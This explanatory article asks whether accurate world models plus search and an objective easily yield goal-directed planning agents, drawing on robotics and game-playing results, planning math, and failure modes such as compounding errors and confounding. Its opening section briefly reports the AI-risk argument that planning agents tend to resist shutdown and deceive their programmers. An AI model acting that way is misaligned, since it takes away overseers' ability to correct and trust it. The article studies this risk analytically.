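# From world models to planning agents: does accurate prediction make goal-directed AI easy to reach?

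## What is the argument from world models to planning agents?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned approximation of how an environment changes. Given a state of the environment and an action, it predicts what happens next, for example that a glass pushed off a table will fall. Even a very accurate model may do nothing but predict, whereas an agent acts to bring something about. Some writers on AI risk argue that the step from one to the other is short, because anyone with a good enough model can build a planner by searching over its predictions and choosing the action with the best predicted outcome. Critics reply that predicting an outcome is different from caring about it, and that the missing step is larger than the argument assumes, or different in kind.

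The dispute matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that choose actions for their expected results. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, traces strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers to this way of choosing. A system usually can't produce a result after someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with almost any aim. If a predictive model is easy to turn into an agent, developers who train a network purely to predict are already close to having such a system, whether or not they want one. Otherwise, a machine could know a great deal about the world and remain a tool that people consult.

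### From predicted moves to a picture of the board

The question became practical when researchers found that networks trained only to predict sequences can encode the surroundings that produced them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by outflanking them. Each move was given to the network as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. The network was not given the rules or a picture of the board, and its training did not reward winning. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still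 erred only 0.02% of the time. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to recover the contents of each tile. The best probe got 1.7% of tiles wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about a quarter wrong. When the researchers edited the activations to change the probe's reading of a single tile, the network's move predictions changed to fit the altered board. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network uses a simpler code, which marks each tile as mine, yours or empty relative to the player whose turn it is, and that simple vector arithmetic on this code controls the network's behaviour.

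What the probes recovered is a state representation, an internal encoding of how things are now. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep this apart from a world model proper, and they cite the Othello work as an instance of the looser usage. For them a world model approximates the environment's transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when action a occurs in state s, and the approximation P̂ has to stay within some fixed error ε:

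|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses "world model" more broadly, to cover learned knowledge of an environment's structure or state as well as of how it changes, but agrees that an encoding alone does not specify how the environment evolves. A planner needs knowledge of how the environment changes, because it has to compare what would follow from actions not yet taken. Othello-GPT is an intermediate case. It must in some way compute how moves flip discs, or its encoding would not stay correct as the game goes on. But the probes recover the position after moves already made, not a forecast of where a candidate move would lead.

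A predictor, meaning any system trained to assign accurate probabilities to observations or statements, is not necessarily a world model in the narrow sense either. A network trained on video without any record of the actions behind it learns what usually happens next. As Zhu observes, such a network averages over the behaviour in its data, which limits its use for planning. Video of drivers braking at red lights supports the forecast that the next car will stop, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if the driver did not brake.

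### A robot with two routes

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a loading dock, and its world model gives the probabilities in the first two columns below.

| Route | Reaches the dock | Breaks a crate | Score for arrival alone | Score with +1 for arriving, −1 for a broken crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A predictor outputs these probabilities but does not choose a route. To choose, a planner needs an objective by which to score outcomes. If the objective counts only arrival, the left route scores 0.9 and the right route 0.7, so the planner picks left. If a broken crate subtracts one point, the left route drops to 0.6 and the planner picks right. More generally, if a broken crate subtracts c points, the left route scores 0.9 − 0.3c, which falls below 0.7 once c exceeds two thirds. The world model does not determine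 c. A vandal who wanted broken crates could use the same forecasts to send the robot left.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the same point with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Levine adds that a friendly goal is not enough, since a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address will set the pizza down in traffic. The warehouse robot could make the same kind of error. If its model wrongly put the left route's chance of breakage at 0.05, the robot would choose left even under the careful objective, by 0.85 to 0.7.

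Search generates several candidate actions or plans, scores them by the objective and keeps the best. For the robot, this means comparing two numbers. Planning is a broader term for choosing present actions using a representation of what they would lead to. A policy maps situations, and sometimes goals, to actions, with or without planning. For example, a robot that turns right at the fork because right turns worked well in earlier practice has a policy but uses no forecast.

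A consequentialist agent, as Arbital defines it, is a system that produces its outputs because it forecasts that they will lead to outcomes it prefers. The term is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of consequentialism. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist agent within chess. Arbital's word for cases like the robot with the habit of turning right is pseudoconsequentialist. Their behaviour looks aimed at a result because earlier selection kept whatever had led to that result, as when a program learns the video game Pong by repeating paddle movements that won before. The two kinds of system respond differently when their surroundings change. If the crates are moved to the right-hand route, a planner with an up-to-date model can switch to the left at once, while the robot keeps its habit until new training removes it.

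*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a kind of AI designed to be non-agentic, divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. In these terms, the robot's world model supplies only intelligence. The robot's motors are its affordances, and its goal-directedness comes from the objective and the search that applies it.

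### The four premises

The argument that planning agents are a short step from world models starts with how little the robot needed beyond its model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more elaborate machine of the same kind, an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

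The forum essay *Steering systems* extends the pattern to a program that controls a web browser, and stresses that none of the parts has to be an agent. One part predicts, another scores, another proposes actions, and a few lines of ordinary code join them. Part of its evidence is that training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, whereas a single developer can write the script that chains calls to such a model into something that pursues a task. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, another forum essay, likewise calls the search algorithm "probably fairly simple" compared with the knowledge it would draw on.

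Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Trained networks acquire accurate world models.
2. Given an accurate world model, a planner needs only search and an objective.
3. Training or developers will supply both.
4. The resulting system selects actions for their consequences, which makes it a consequentialist agent.

Othello-GPT lends some support to the claim that networks acquire world models, and so does an argument from Zhu. A record of interaction is a string of observations and actions, so a network that learns to continue such strings learns, among other things, what tends to follow an action. The main objection is that a network can fit every transition it has seen without learning the rules behind them. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested this in artificial worlds of 1,024 states, where the transitions shown in training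 and a rule (for instance, that moving left undoes moving right) together determined the transitions held back. Networks trained to predict the next state learned the transitions they saw but did no better than chance on the rest. A different training setup, which hid the intermediate states, raised accuracy to 96% on average for three of the four non-trivial kinds of rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in models that excel at predicting the next item in a sequence. When adapted to new tasks, these models often show little tendency to build on the true world model, and may be relying on coarser encodings of the state.

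When there are only two routes to compare, a planner needs only search and an objective, almost by definition. This is less obvious when there are many options. Ten choices at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to score one by one. *Steering systems* therefore includes in its design a component that selects the actions worth examining, and concedes that this component does most of the planning. The word "only" may therefore hide the hardest part, which is finding good candidates. The essay answers this objection by arguing that the component need not be an agent, just as a person who lists ten possible plans on request is not pursuing a goal of their own.

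The premise that training or developers will supply the missing parts could come true in two ways. Developers may add the parts deliberately in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and acts on its outputs. Or training may produce them without anyone intending it, by creating a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs a search according to its own objective. Arbital cites evolution as a precedent for this second way. Natural selection does not forecast, but strong selection for reproduction eventually produced humans, who forecast and plan. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence, predicts that developers will not stop short of building machines that can invent new sciences and industries, because the market for them is so large.

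The objection is that people can train a capable predictor without giving it any objective about the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with consequence-invariant training, in which the real effects of a system's outputs never influence which version of the system training selects. Any agency would then be in code outside the predictor, which people can audit. Their safety proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, and they describe one part of the design, the processing of source texts, only as a list of requirements.

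A system with a model, an objective and a search that decides what it does selects actions for their consequences by construction. The fourth premise is open to dispute when nobody wrote the search and the only evidence is that a network represents consequences somewhere and behaves capably. The objection is that a system can represent an action's consequences without choosing the action because of them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honest prediction of agents and their actions from predictions made to influence outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably be fatal to humanity, call the two abilities prediction and steering. For example, a system can take account of a burglar's plans to predict what the burglar will do next without carrying out a burglary itself.

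*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined safety checks that use a world model to predict the results of a language-model agent's actions, and found that even reliable predictions may not shape the agent's decisions as intended. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* accepts the argument's conclusion for future superintelligence, but attributes the abilities of present language models almost entirely to imitation of people. On that account, a model can produce the step a skilled person would take next without itself working out where the step leads. Arbital's article, however, argues that an AI that imitates a person's planning must represent that planning somewhere inside itself.

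## How does adding search turn a predictive model into a planner?

Engineers already build planners in the way the second premise describes, by running a search with an objective on top of a learned model. The usual name for this is model predictive control. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard recipe: take a model of how states change, a reward function and the current state, and look for the actions that earn the most reward over the next H steps. If P̂ is the learned model and r(s) is the score of a state s, the planner looks for the actions

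(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H₋₁)* = argmax E_P̂ [ r(sₜ₊₁) + r(sₜ₊₂) + … + r(sₜ₊H) ]

where E_P̂ is the average over the futures that the model predicts for those actions. The warehouse robot solved this problem with H = 1 and two possible actions. Because P̂ and r enter the formula separately, a builder can replace the objective without touching the model. What the formula leaves open is how to find the maximum when there are too many sequences to check, and engineers have several ways of doing that.

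### Sampling sequences and replanning

The simplest method is to guess many times. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) sets out the loop:

1. Generate a batch of random but sensible action sequences.
2. Run each one through the learned model to get an imagined trajectory.
3. Add up the predicted reward along each trajectory and pick the sequence with the highest total.
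4. Execute only its first few actions, observe the real result and start again.

Replanning matters because small prediction errors accumulate over a long imagined trajectory, and each new observation corrects them. The reward in this system is also a learned model, trained on human preferences.

A common refinement, the cross-entropy method, uses guesses more efficiently. The planner draws candidates from a bell curve over actions, keeps the best few, shifts and narrows the curve to fit them, and draws again. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used this method to control a robot arm with a model trained on video. A person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner minimises the distance between the encodings of the predicted scene and the picture. Choosing one action took 16 seconds on a single graphics card, with 800 samples in each of ten rounds.

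Here, ordinary code executes the highest-scoring action sequence, so the predictions always affect what the agent does, unlike in the guardrail experiments with language-model agents.

### Tree search

Sampling whole action sequences wastes computation on plans that start badly. Tree search builds plans one action at a time and concentrates on those that start well. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known form, repeatedly follows a path of actions from the current state, favouring actions that have scored well or rarely been tried. At the end of the path it adds a new state to the tree, estimates how good that state is, and updates the score of every action that led there.

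AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, shows how much search can add. With tree search it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, the same network reached 3,055 by playing the move it rated highest. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four, and the gap here is 2,130 points. But AlphaGo Zero's search used the exact rules of Go, not a learned world model. Its network was also trained to imitate the moves that earlier searches selected, so even the version without search benefited from search.

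MuZero, its successor, learned its own model and matched the earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules during search. This showed that tree search can use a learned model. It is weaker evidence that an objective can be added to a finished predictor, because MuZero's model was trained from the start to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves.

Tree search is harder to apply to robots, because an arm can move in infinitely many ways and a tree needs a limited number of branches. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls tree search infeasible for such continuous actions. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) made it workable by training a second network to propose a few plausible actions at each branch. Their world model and action sampler learned from a few hours of unstructured play with the robot, and the planner worked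 on three real tasks. On a standard simulated test, it did significantly better than behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. The sampler also steered the search away from actions whose results the world model hallucinated.

### Practising inside the model

Sampling and tree search repeat their computation at every decision. A builder can instead train a policy in advance, using runs simulated by the world model. Each run starts from a recorded situation. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and a reward predictor scores it. Over many runs, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely. The trained policy, called an amortised policy, then gives good actions directly, without a new search for each decision.

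The Dreamer systems work this way. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. When the researchers blocked different training signals from shaping the system's internal representations, they found that it relied mostly on the prediction signal and much less on reward. This fits the view that most of an agent's knowledge is in its world model.

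*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that never played the real game during training. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The researchers then added components that predict actions and rewards for a given task, froze the main network, and trained the policy in imagined games. They also kept information about the task from flowing back into the world model, so the task can affect a predicted future only by changing which actions the policy takes.

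The team then tested the agent in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an imitation-learning policy built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of games, but no earlier agent trained only on recorded games had found one, and a diamond takes an experienced player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. But the researchers helped the agent with its objective by turning events in the recordings into rewards for 20 tasks and, during the test, prompting it with a fixed series of these tasks that leads to diamonds.

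### Asking a sequence model for a good outcome

Decision Transformer (2021) chooses actions without search or imagined practice. According to Zhu, the network learns to predict recorded actions from past observations, past actions and the total reward still to be earned. A person sets the objective by entering a high reward as an input number, and the network outputs the actions likely to accompany it.

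This is cheaper than planning, but it doesn't maximise anything. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action a, given a good outcome, is

P(a | s, good) ∝ P(a | s) × P(good | s, a)

so the habits in the data still count. Suppose that the warehouse robot, with the same chances of reaching the dock as before (0.9 by the left route, 0.7 by the right), went left in 20% of its recorded runs. Among the successful runs, the share that went left is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or about 24%. A planner scoring arrival alone would go left every time, whereas a network conditioned on arrival would usually still go right. The two methods agree only when the outcome almost determines the action, for example if the right route never reached the dock.

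### Best-of-n and language models as simulators

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n selection, which samples n outputs from a model, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It uses random sampling but no replanning, and anyone who can call a language model in a loop can do it.

It is possible to calculate how far this moves a model from its ordinary behaviour. Rank the model's outputs by score, and let u be the fraction of them that a given output beats. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old:

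∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, because ties and repeated outputs reduce the effect of selection, to zero if the model always gives the same answer.

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. Best-of-n can also make any single output at most n times more likely, so a plan that a model would produce once in a million attempts comes out at most once in 10,000 when n is 100. A builder who wants plans far from what the model usually produces needs a better source of candidates or a search that improves them.

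Language models can also serve as the world model. Zhu lists several systems that use one as a simulator for web agents. One of them, WebDreamer, has a language model describe in words what would probably happen after each of several possible clicks and rate how far each result would advance the user's task. It then performs the click with the best rating. Simulation is useful here because some actions on a real website, such as buying a ticket, are hard to undo. An earlier system, Reasoning via Planning (2023), ran Monte Carlo tree search using a single language model to propose steps and predict the state each would produce. On a plan-writing task, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model with this search did 33% better, in relative terms, than GPT-4 reasoning step by step without it. In both systems, the objective came from the user's request and the developers' scoring rules.

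### Frozen models with goals supplied afterwards

In systems such as MuZero, it is unclear how much the reward contributed to the model. A more direct test is to train a model without any reward, freeze it, and then supply a goal. Robotics researchers have done this several times.

Assran and colleagues first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video. It could fill in missing parts of a video, but its predictions didn't account for a robot's possible actions. To make it a world model in the narrow sense, they froze the video encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The recordings included successes and failures, with no labels for the outcome or the task. The team then ran the planner on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the data.

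The arms reached a target position in every trial, and grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. They picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Each lab ran ten trials of each task. Octo, a policy that learned from imitation and also received goal images, succeeded at pick-and-place in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. But people did some of the planning. For pick-and-place they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the program moved to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one.

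*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the cleanest demonstration that the objective is a separate part of the planner. In a much simpler setting, the team trained a model of a dot moving between two rooms and used it to plan routes to chosen locations. They then reversed the sign of the planning cost, so that the planner maximised the distance to its goal instead of minimising it, and set a pursuer's position as the goal. The planner fled from the pursuer without any further training. It evaded capture better than a similarly reversed version of HILP, a method that learns a policy for moving in any direction.

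With plentiful, good data, the planner reached its goal 79.6% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for policies trained without a dynamics model. The planner did better when conditions changed. After training on only five maze layouts, it was the only method that could find its way through new ones.

### When a goal and a search are not enough

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeated the pick-and-place task from the V-JEPA 2 experiment with only a picture of the final result, instead of three pictures, and the same kind of planner succeeded in 0% of trials. To move a cup, the arm often has to take steps that make the scene look less like the goal, such as lifting the cup before carrying it across. A planner that looks a short way ahead and scores each result by its similarity to the goal rejects those steps.

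To fix this, the researchers added a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time. A search over this model finds a rough path to the goal, and the first predicted state on the path becomes the target for the detailed planner. Success rose to 70% for the cup and 60% for the box, over 50 trials each. Both models learned only to predict, so the improvement didn't require a reward or a trained policy.

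It is tempting to blame such failures on inaccurate predictions, but Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner can stall even when its predictions are exact and its short search finds the best available option. In their example, the only route runs along the curve (x, x²) towards a goal at x = 2. The squared distance to the goal is

D(x) = (x − 2)² + (x² − 4)²

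This distance is about 15.3 at x = −1.5, rises to 18 at x = −1 and 20 at x = 0, then falls to zero at the goal. If a planner searches only five small steps ahead, every move it considers increases the distance, so it stays where it is forever.

The team also tested this on frozen models in four simulated tasks, with goals 100 to 150 actions away. Scoring by distance to the final goal gave an average success rate of 9.2%. They then had the planner find a stretch in recorded trajectories that began like the current scene and ended like the goal, and aim for an image from near the start of that stretch. Success rose to 59.8% with the same model and search. More computation did not make up for using the distant goal, since two rounds of search towards the nearby target beat 30 rounds towards the final goal on every task.

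One comparison in the study suggests that planning adds little when recorded actions already suit the task. When the records included actions as well as images, replaying the actions from the best-matching record succeeded 83.0% of the time. Using the world model to choose among eight recorded options raised this by only 0.8 points, to 83.8%. When the researchers displaced the starting positions, so that the old actions fitted less well, replaying succeeded 65.6% of the time and choosing with the model succeeded 72.3% of the time, a gain of 6.7 points.

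Better candidate actions can also greatly improve a planner. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model both to predict future states and to generate actions, and used the generated actions as the planner's candidates. Success on tasks that involve contact with objects rose from 28.6% with earlier planners of this family to 89.7%, and planning was 32 times faster. This supports the concession in *Steering systems* that the component that selects candidates does much of the planning. It also supports that essay's reply, since none of these additions pursues a goal unless someone attaches one.

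### What the parts cost, and who supplies the objective

The world model usually takes the most computing power to build, though not always. Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised chips. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 15 million parameters that trained on one graphics card in a few hours, using recorded images and actions without rewards. With its parameters fixed, the model planned towards goal images in under a second and was competitive with much larger models on several simple control tasks. The paper lists short planning horizons as one of the model's main limitations.

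A video model can learn the effects of actions from relatively little action data. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of actions gave. So in this case, about 4% of the action data closed most of the gap between a model that predicts video and one that can support planning.

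The search is easy to write, because the standard algorithms are public, but it can be slow to run. Sobal and colleagues found that evaluating their planner took about 100 times as long as evaluating policies that act without planning. An agent that practises in imagination does that computation during training instead.

The objective can be almost free, as when it is a photograph or a minus sign. In every system here, people chose it or wrote the code that did:

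| System | Did reward help train the model? | How it selects actions | Who supplied the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Uses exact rules; its network learned from wins and losses | Tree search | Designers, from the rules of Go |
| MuZero | Yes | Tree search | Designers, from each game's score |
| Decision Transformer | Yes, as an input | Predicts actions that fit a requested reward | Designers defined the reward; the user requests an amount |
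| Dreamer 4 | Not in the first stage; added later | Policy trained in imagination | Researchers, from events in recorded games |
| V-JEPA 2 robot planner | No | Sampling and replanning | People, as one to three pictures |
| Two-room planner | No | Sampling and replanning | Researchers, as a location to reach or avoid |
| Planner with recorded waypoints | No | Sampling and replanning | Researchers set the final goal; code retrieved the waypoints |
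| WebDreamer | Not required | Scores simulated results of clicks | User's request and developers' scoring prompt |

The premise holds up well for the robots with frozen models. A person could turn a network that had learned only to predict into a system that pursued a goal without retraining the network, and could reverse the goal just as easily. But the tasks were small, and their goals were states that a picture or a position could specify.

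Many objectives are not like that. The 2022 forum proposal *Finding Goals in the World Model* tries to give a planner the values of a human operator. It would train a model purely to predict, infer the operator's preferences from the model's representation of that person, and then attach a hard-coded search that maximises them. The proposal admits that it has no way, even in principle, to identify all the computations inside a neural network that it would need to examine. It also considers the objection that powerful search is too complicated to write by hand and would have to be learned. It answers that a simple search might carry out a more complex one by writing down a plan and revising it, but one of its writers afterwards expected the core of intelligence to be a learned search inside a network trained as a whole.

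The objection about search counts against the short-step argument, because it would mean that the hardest part of planning still has to be learned in training. The difficulty of specifying human values does not count against the argument, because it makes a planner with the intended objective hard to build but leaves a planner with some objective easy to build.

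## What goes wrong when search runs on an imperfect model?

Results from the robots with frozen models support the second premise on small tasks, that a planner with an accurate world model needs only search and an objective. But a model is usually called accurate if it predicts well on average, one step ahead, on data like its training data. A planner instead chains many predictions together, acts on the highest-scoring plan, and needs predictions for actions that the people in the recordings would not have taken.

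### Errors that build up over a plan

A model that is right 99% of the time per step gets all of 100 steps right only 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. This assumes that errors strike independently and that one error spoils everything after it. When predictions are quantities such as positions, the damage depends on the system. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error already present by L. After H steps the error can reach

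ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose a model adds an error of up to ε at each step, and each step can multiply the existing error by up to L. If L is 1.1, the total error can reach about 1,160ε after fifty steps, but if L is 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε. Small errors grow in a system like a pencil balanced on its tip and shrink in one like a marble settling in a bowl. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this form. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) found that the system's own dynamics affected the size of long-range errors more than anything else they varied, including data collection and model training.

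Many prediction errors are harmless. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a language model to predict what happens next in text-based environments. They let agents complete tasks inside its predictions, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. On household tasks, the model predicted 99.9% of single steps exactly, and the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions chosen in the real environment. For online shopping, it predicted 79% of steps exactly, and the replayed actions succeeded 67% as often. If every wrong prediction had ruined the plan, only 49% of purchases could have succeeded, even if each took just three steps.

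The usual remedy is replanning every few steps. Over five steps, the 99% model makes no errors 95% of the time. But looking only a few steps ahead makes it hard to choose actions for distant targets. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured this problem on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. A planner that looked five steps ahead could rank actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. Even when the planner used the simulator itself, which makes no errors, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The learned model did about as well at twenty steps, with 40%.

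So most of the failures at twenty steps came from not looking far enough ahead, a problem that Liu and colleagues proved can stall a search even when its predictions are exact. Here, planning further ahead helped more than the extra error hurt. For distant goals, a short-horizon planner that acted without observing the results succeeded in 23% of episodes, and replanning raised this to 30%. Planning all the way to the goal gave 47%, and using nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration gave 76%.

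### Search selects the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner scores 100 plans that all have a true value of 0, and the model's error on each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score averages about 2.5. With 10,000 plans, the average rises to about 3.9. A more thorough search makes the chosen plan look better while its true value stays at 0. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

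Real plans differ in value, so search usually gains something. If true values vary with standard deviation τ and errors with standard deviation σ, then on average a fraction

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of a plan's apparent advantage is real. When τ and σ are both 1, the best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth about 3.5 and is really worth about 1.8. The trouble grows when a search has narrowed to plans of nearly equal worth, because τ is then small and the errors decide the winner.

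Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this in a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Their planner used the cross-entropy method, and they executed its current plan after every round of guesses. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The share of a predicted difference between two plans that appeared when the plans were executed fell from about 85% at round 10 to 44% by round 20. The predicted cost was almost useless for identifying which plans would fail.

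The flaw came from the training data, in which the video frames showed the agent moving two units per unit of action but the stored positions changed by only one. The model learned this mismatch, its ordinary test error did not reveal it, and the search chose oversized actions that exploited it. This does not happen everywhere. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes a door-opening task in which the model ranked two plans in the wrong order. The plan that search preferred had a predicted cost of 0.79 and a real cost of 1.67. The other plan had a predicted cost of 1.01 but a real cost of 0.35, and it opened the door.

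One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any plan whose predictions look unreliable. A common way to detect such predictions is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. In the two-room task, Tian and colleagues raised success from 39% to 61% with such a penalty. But disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share, and models trained on the same faulty records may make the same mistake. Success rose to 76% with a different check, in which a small extra network estimated the actions from the predicted states and the planner penalised plans whose actions did not match the estimates. This was close to the 82% that the researchers achieved by correcting the position data, and the check added at most 3.1% to planning time. However, it did not help planners that had no such problem, and in one block-pushing test success fell from 67% to 52%.

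Another remedy is to gather fresh data where the planner goes. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that a model trained on 200 control tasks made its worst errors where training data was sparse, and that signs of instability in its predictions identified those areas. They used these signs to choose what to try next, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories.

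Retraining a world model on fresh data does not always improve planning. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that adjusts its actions by following the slope of the predicted cost. They ran its plans in a simulator and retrained the model on the resulting trajectories. Success rose from 68% to 88% in a maze but did not change on the other two tasks. Training the model on small distortions of its inputs, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible, worked better, raising success by 16 to 34 points on tasks such as pushing a block and reaching with an arm. This was probably because it smoothed the cost surface, which retraining on new trajectories had left as jagged as before.

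### What follows an action and what the action causes

A model can predict recorded data perfectly and still mislead a planner. Suppose a hospital's records cover 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and doctors give a certain drug mainly to the severe cases. The records leave out how ill each patient was.

| Patients | Number given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
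| 1,000 severe cases | 900 | 60% | 40% |
| 1,000 mild cases | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| All, as the records show | 1,000 | 63.5% | 85% |
| All, if everyone had the same treatment | 2,000 or none | 77.5% | 65% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records, patients who received it died more often because they were sicker to begin with. A model that predicts 63.5% survival with the drug and 85% without it is correct as long as doctors keep deciding who gets the drug. A planner that used these predictions to maximise survival would withhold the drug from everyone, and overall survival would drop from 74% to 65%.

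The two kinds of prediction differ in how they weight severity, s:

P(survive | drug) = Σₛ P(survive | drug, s) · P(s | drug) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.635

P(survive | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(survive | drug, s) · P(s) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.775

The notation do(drug) means that someone sets the treatment regardless of the patient's condition. More records of the same kind would make the figures more precise but still misleading. Recording severity or giving the drug to patients at random would solve the problem. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies the general case, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the action and its reward.

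A related error arises when a system takes its own choices as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without the prize's location, learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. If the system then picks a box at random, the model still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. The paper distinguishes this self-delusion from ordinary confounding in recorded data, but both arise from a hidden factor.

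Self-delusion can also grow over time. In another of the paper's examples, an expert plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a system imitating the expert pulls machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the system treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double overall. The system that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of the three sample runs. When it treated its own pulls as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it ended up favouring the best machine in all three.

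A system can learn to do this if an expert is available during training. The system acts, the expert shows what they would have done, and training penalises the system for having given that choice a low probability. Ortega and colleagues described learning this from recordings alone as an open problem. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not be enough without some assumptions about the hidden factor. The problem shrinks when observations reveal that factor, as they would if the boxes were transparent.

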